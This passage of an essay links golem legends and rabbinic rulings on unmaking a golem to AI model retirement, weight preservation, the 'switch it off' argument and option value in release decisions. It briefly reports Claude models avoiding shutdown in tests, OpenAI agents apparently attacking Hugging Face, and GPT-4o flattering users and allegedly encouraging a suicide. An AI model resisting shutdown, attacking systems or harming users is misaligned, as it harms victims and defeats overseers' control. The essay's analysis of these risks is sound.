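The attic legend is older than Rosenberg's book. In Frankl's early version, printed by the Posen Library, the clay stays under the roof because people believe misfortune would strike the workers. Rosenberg replaced this fear with a rabbi's order.

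Another story makes the ban look older still. Yechezkel Landau, the chief rabbi of Prague, who died in 1793, is said to have wanted to see the remains. He fasted, bathed in a ritual bath, put on his prayer shawl and phylacteries (small boxes of scripture that men wear for prayer) and started up the steps to the attic. At the top he hesitated, came down trembling without having looked inside, and renewed the ban. If this happened, people in Prague were already connecting the attic with Loew's golem in Landau's lifetime. But Weil did not mention Loew's golem in his sermon of 1780, and Leiman concludes that the connection arose between 1780 and 1835. Landau was alive for only the first 13 years of that period, so the story is more likely a later addition.

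Builders who renovated the attic in 1883 found no golem, and neither did a film crew that visited in 1984. Yosef Yitzchok Schneersohn, the leader of the Lubavitch Hasidim, went up between those dates. Leiman gives three accounts of what he said afterwards. In one he declined to answer, and in another he said he had seen "what remained of him". In the third, from his daughter, he said he had seen the form of a man, wrapped up and lying on its side among dust and discarded holy writings. This resembles the scene in Rosenberg's book, which may have shaped what Schneersohn saw or what his daughter remembered. He visited after the renovation, so a body would have had to escape the builders' notice or arrive later.

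People told similar stories about synagogue attics in Posen and Vilna. Few people went into these attics, and heaps of old books and cloth could easily look like a body in poor light. The Prague legend has survived the failed searches. In some versions, a thief carries the golem off and buries it elsewhere in the city. Lüdicke (2016), in *Legendary Prague*, describes the rumour of remains in an inaccessible room as still current.

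### Whether unmaking a golem is killing

Zvi Ashkenazi, a descendant of Elijah of Chelm and the father of Jacob Emden, considered this question in a legal opinion on whether a man made with *Sefer Yetzirah* could count towards the ten men whom Jewish law requires for certain public prayers. Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans* (2025) dates the opinion to 1712 and credits it with bringing the golem into Jewish law.

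Ashkenazi, in *Chakham Tzvi 93*, begins with an argument on each side. The prayers sanctify God "within the children of Israel" (Leviticus 22:32), and a golem is not anyone's child. On the other hand, the Talmud treats someone who raises an orphan as the orphan's parent, and what the righteous make might likewise count as their offspring. He settles the matter by looking at what Rabbi Zeira did to Rava's silent man:

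1. Zeira killed the man by telling him to return to his dust.
2. A man who could complete a group of ten would have been useful.
3. Zeira would not have removed something useful from the world.
4. Therefore Rava's man could not have counted towards the ten.

Ashkenazi uses the ordinary Hebrew verb for killing, but he adds that Zeira was not guilty of bloodshed. He bases this on the wording of Genesis 9:6. Most translators take the verse to mean that whoever sheds human blood will have his own blood shed by a human. The Hebrew can also be divided to refer to the blood of "a human within a human", meaning a child in the womb. The Talmud mentions this reading to protect the unborn (Sanhedrin 57b), while Ashkenazi uses it to exclude anyone who did not form in a womb from the verse's protection.

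On this reading, nobody could have murdered Adam or Eve, which is hard to accept. Ashkenazi acknowledges that the verse has other interpretations. He uses it to clear Zeira of bloodshed, but he bases his ruling about prayer on usefulness. Jewish Journal's summary gives the impression that the ruling depends on the verse. In that summary, Ashkenazi reasons that the man cannot have been fully human because Zeira was not considered a murderer.

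Usefulness is a weak basis for the ruling, because Zeira might have destroyed something useful if it was also dangerous. Grossman (2024), in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*, reports that the eighteenth-century rabbi Chaim Yosef David Azulai suggested Zeira destroyed the man because he feared what the man would become. Tzadok of Lublin, a nineteenth-century rabbi, agreed and cited the injury to Elijah of Chelm. A columnist in Jewish Link (2025) calls Ashkenazi's reasoning "hardly rigorous", but also mistakenly says that Zeira, rather than Rava, created the man.

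Even so, one idea in the third premise does not depend on the golem being human. Ashkenazi thinks it would have been wrong to destroy a useful being, even though it was not murder. On that view, a maker needs some reason to unmake his golem, but it need not be strong enough to justify killing a person.

Other authorities looked at the man's mind rather than his birth. Emden disagreed with his father's approach and held that Rava's man had no intelligence. In Emden's view, the man could carry out an errand only by following gestures, as a trained dog can, so he was an animal in human shape. Gershon Henoch Leiner, a nineteenth-century Hasidic rabbi, asked whether a dead golem defiles as a human corpse does, the problem that Katz faces in Rosenberg's book. Leiner thought that Zeira could destroy Rava's man because the man was incomplete. But he wrote that a complete man made by a perfectly righteous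 person would have the same legal standing as one God had created.

Rosenfeld (2019) builds on Leiner in *Human Identity*, a 1970s essay that the journal *Tradition* later put online. Rosenfeld, a computer scientist and rabbi, argues that even an intelligent computer could count as human in Jewish law. Its shape would not matter, since a child of human parents is human whatever it looks like, and being made by people might take the place of having human parents. He cites a passage in the Jerusalem Talmud that mocks judging by appearance, in which a creature with a man's body and an animal's face is reading from the Torah when someone tells it to come and be slaughtered.

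Rosenfeld's claim that "virtually all the authorities" would treat an intelligent golem as human is too strong. Under Ashkenazi's reading of Genesis, killing a golem would not be bloodshed however intelligent it was. Grossman also cites Avraham Karelitz, a leading twentieth-century authority, who thought that a being made with *Sefer Yetzirah* probably had none of the rights of a human. Rosenfeld also admits that he cannot define intelligence. He links it to speech, the ability that Zeira tested, but many people who talk to chatbots every day doubt that the chatbots understand anything. Emden's distinction between understanding language and responding to signals is more relevant to that dispute than Zeira's test is.

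Because of this danger, Tzadok wrote that people should make such a being only for a particular need and return it to dust immediately afterwards. He used the rule to explain why two rabbis in the Talmud made their calf on Sabbath eve. If they had made it earlier in the week, it would have grown and become harmful before they could eat it.

### What AI companies keep

AI companies regularly retire old models, but they don't have to destroy them. A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone with the weights and the right software can run the model again on other machines. A company can replace the chips, just as the golem makers could replace the clay. Losing the weights would be more like losing the makers' knowledge, which they could not replace, because recreating the weights would be very expensive and they might never come out the same.

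On 4 November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily in its own work, for at least as long as the company exists. Haggstrom quotes the promise in *On model weight preservation*. Storing the weights is cheap. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which would cost $16 a month to store in the cloud at 2 cents a gigabyte. The larger expense is keeping models publicly available, because the company needs chips and staff for each one it offers.

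An ordinary retirement is still a termination by the definitions used here, since Anthropic does not intend to run the model for the public again. Keeping the weights only allows the company to reverse that decision. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praises the promise to keep them as more than he had seen from any other laboratory, but thinks preserving some form of access is harder.

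Anthropic also interviews models before it retires them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 expressed mostly neutral views about its retirement. It asked the company to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users attached to particular models, and Anthropic did both. The interview is poor evidence that the model cared about either request, because training and the wording of the questions influence what a model says. But acting on the requests took little effort, and users benefited whether or not the model had any preferences.

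Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process, on 5 January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists the drawbacks of retiring models: users lose a model they value, researchers can no longer study it, and retirement may pose risks to safety and to the model's welfare. Anthropic made an exception for Opus 3 and kept it available to some users. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* notes that the company has not promised to do the same for later models.

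The safety concern arose from tests in which some Claude models tried to avoid being shut down. A model that expects its developers to keep its weights may have less reason to resist retirement. This might help with a model that has picked up a humanlike fear of death from its training data. It wouldn't help with Russell's robot, which resists shutdown because it has to be running to deliver coffee.

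Preservation is also risky when a company stops a model because it is dangerous. As long as the weights exist, someone can steal them, or a later manager with different priorities can start the model again. Tzadok's rule would favour deleting them, but that would destroy the best evidence of what went wrong, which investigators may need. A company can reduce the risk by storing the weights offline and requiring several people to approve any use. Unlike the ban on entering the attic, these restrictions would guard a model that still works.

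### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others had come to see it as a friend. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back.

OpenAI announced the second withdrawal on 29 January 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could be several hundred thousand people. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Some users protested again, but this time the company did not reverse the decision.

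When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August, users regained almost everything they had lost, since it was the same model and they had missed only a few days. After OpenAI withdrew it again in February, they could still read their old conversations but could continue them only with a newer model. Only OpenAI can bring GPT-4o back, because it never published the weights.

OpenAI also brought back a model that some people blamed for serious harm. Later in August 2025, the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death, which neither withdrawal of the model could undo.

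### Harm that outlives a stop

OpenAI can withdraw GPT-4o because people use it on computers that OpenAI controls. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up that power. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted a public link to the files. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already downloaded them. The developer of a published model can stop offering it and release a safer version, but can't make anyone delete the old one.

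Publishing weights also has benefits. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, nobody could have taken the model away from the people who wanted to keep it. Independent researchers can use published weights to repeat old experiments after a company retires a model. The benefits and the danger both arise because the developer no longer controls the copies, so no rule can keep the benefits and remove the danger.

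The attack on Hugging Face had done its harm before anyone at OpenAI knew there was something to stop. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it moved to contain them.

Containing the agents on 20 July could prevent another attack but not undo the first. After a break-in, a company can replace its passwords and rebuild its computers, but it cannot make confidential information secret again once an intruder has read it. Similarly, in Emden's version of the Chelm tale, the rabbi keeps the scar on his face after the golem returns to dust.

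### "If it goes wrong, we can switch it off"

People often answer worries about AI by saying that anyone can switch a computer off. As a reason to go ahead with a risky system, this answer depends on five premises:

1. People will notice the problem in time.
2. They will be able to reach the switch.
3. They will be willing to use it.
4. Stopping the system will end the harm.
5. People can then restore the earlier state.

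Without the fifth premise, the other four still support the weaker conclusion that people can limit the damage. That is often enough to justify a risk, just as a fire brigade is useful even though it can't restore what has burned. The problem arises when someone argues for the weaker conclusion and then acts as if they had shown that mistakes do no harm.

**Noticing in time.** Users can quickly notice when a product misbehaves. They complained about the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and OpenAI acted on the complaints. Companies can also monitor their systems automatically, which should catch many problems before the public sees them. But the Hugging Face attack lasted at most three days, and OpenAI took another week to trace it to its own agents. Slow harms can be harder to notice than attacks. If a model gives slightly worse medical advice than a doctor would, individual patients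 may not be able to tell, and the harm will appear only when someone compares thousands of cases.

**Reaching the switch.** The most capable models need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so they mostly run in data centres whose owners can cut them off. This is a strong reason to think today's largest systems can be stopped, even when their weights are public, because few people can afford to run them. It gets weaker as chips improve and developers fit the same abilities into smaller models. Once a dangerous model can run on an ordinary computer, each copy has to be switched off separately, and most of the owners are strangers. Anyone trying to stop it may not know where all the copies are, whereas the rabbi of Chelm knew where the letter was even after he could no longer reach it.

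Companies are sometimes willing to halt valuable work, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. But when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, it gave way within about a day, even though nobody had claimed that the model was essential. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI withdrew the model to simplify its product, not because it thought the model was dangerous. A company with evidence of danger could better justify a shutdown to its customers. But early evidence is usually disputed, and customers who depend on a system have reason to dispute it.

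**Ending the harm.** Many harms last only while the system keeps acting. A program that sends fraudulent messages stops sending them when someone turns it off, and a golem stops throwing rocks when it loses its name. Other harms continue after the system stops. A false story keeps spreading among people who believe it, and a fault that an AI system has written into other software stays there until someone finds it. Stopping a system can even remove something that is still needed, as it did at Fukushima.

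Computers make it unusually easy to restore an earlier state. A firm with recent backups can recover deleted files exactly, a bank can reverse a mistaken payment, and OpenAI could put back the previous GPT-4o. Money can make up for some of the losses that can't be reversed. But backups can't undo what happened before the records were restored. After a failure, a hospital can recover its patient files, but it can't give back the hours when nobody could read them or revive a patient who died because of the delay.

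All five premises also have to be true at once. If each independently had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 59 per cent. They are probably not independent, since a company that watches its systems carefully is also likely to keep backups. The figure could be as high as 90 per cent if the premises always failed together, or as low as 50 per cent if no two ever did. The 90 per cent chance for each premise is invented, but the range shows why confidence in every step may not justify equal confidence in the whole argument.

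### Deciding before the harm is visible

The British writer David Collingridge described the difficulty with timing, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, members of a British royal commission in the early twentieth century worried about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads, but could hardly have foreseen how thoroughly people would rebuild their towns around cars.

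The dilemma is a problem for Yuval Cherlow, a contemporary Israeli rabbi. Grossman reports that Cherlow would generally permit research unless someone can point unambiguously to the harm it will cause. If Collingridge is right, people can often identify the harm only when it is too late for an easy remedy. Tzadok, at the other extreme, would unmake a being as soon as it had done its job, without waiting for any sign of trouble.

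Collingridge thought that people could go on developing technologies, but should expect to be wrong and prefer decisions they can correct quickly and cheaply. The advice is sensible, but his dilemma can be overstated, because people do sometimes control a technology after it has spread. Governments phased out leaded petrol even though almost every car used it, but this took decades and did not undo the poisoning.

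In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how to value the ability to change course. They considered a piece of wild land that a developer might build on. The developer can wait and still build next year, but nobody can restore the wilderness once he has built. Waiting therefore has extra value whenever people expect to learn something in the meantime, even if they do not mind taking risks.

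The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a published model is worth 10 a year if it is safe, which has a probability of 0.8, and does 15 of harm a year if it isn't. Publication is then worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5

a year on average, or 10 over two years. Alternatively, the developer could keep the weights for the first year and let people use the model on its own computers, which is worth 4. At the end of that year it learns whether the model is safe. If so, it publishes the weights, and if not, it withdraws the model.

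| Choice | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish now | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then publish | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Wait, learn, then publish only if safe | 4 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 12 |
| Offer nothing in year 1, learn, then publish only if safe | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Waiting is the best choice if the developer learns whether the model is safe, but a mistake if it learns nothing. The difference between 12 and 9 is the value of keeping the option open, and it depends entirely on what the developer can learn from the year of restricted use. Collingridge's dilemma applies here too. If the worst dangers appear only after millions of people have the weights, the developer will not find them during that year, and will publish with more confidence than it should have.

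The last row of the table supports the usual reply to arguments for caution, that refusing to build or release something can also do irreversible harm. If waiting means that nobody can use the model, the developer does better to publish at once, even though it might regret doing so. Delaying a system that helps to find new medicines by a year could lead to the deaths of patients who would otherwise have lived, and releasing it later would not bring them back. Arrow and Fisher's method is not biased against building, as long as it counts these losses too.

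The two kinds of loss can still differ in how long they last. In the example, a year without the model forgoes one year's benefits, and the developer can end the delay at any time. Publishing a dangerous model causes a loss of 15 in every year that people misuse it, and nobody can decide to end the misuse. Over ten years instead of two, publishing at once would be worth 50 on average, while offering nothing for the first year and then publishing only if the model proved safe would be worth 72.
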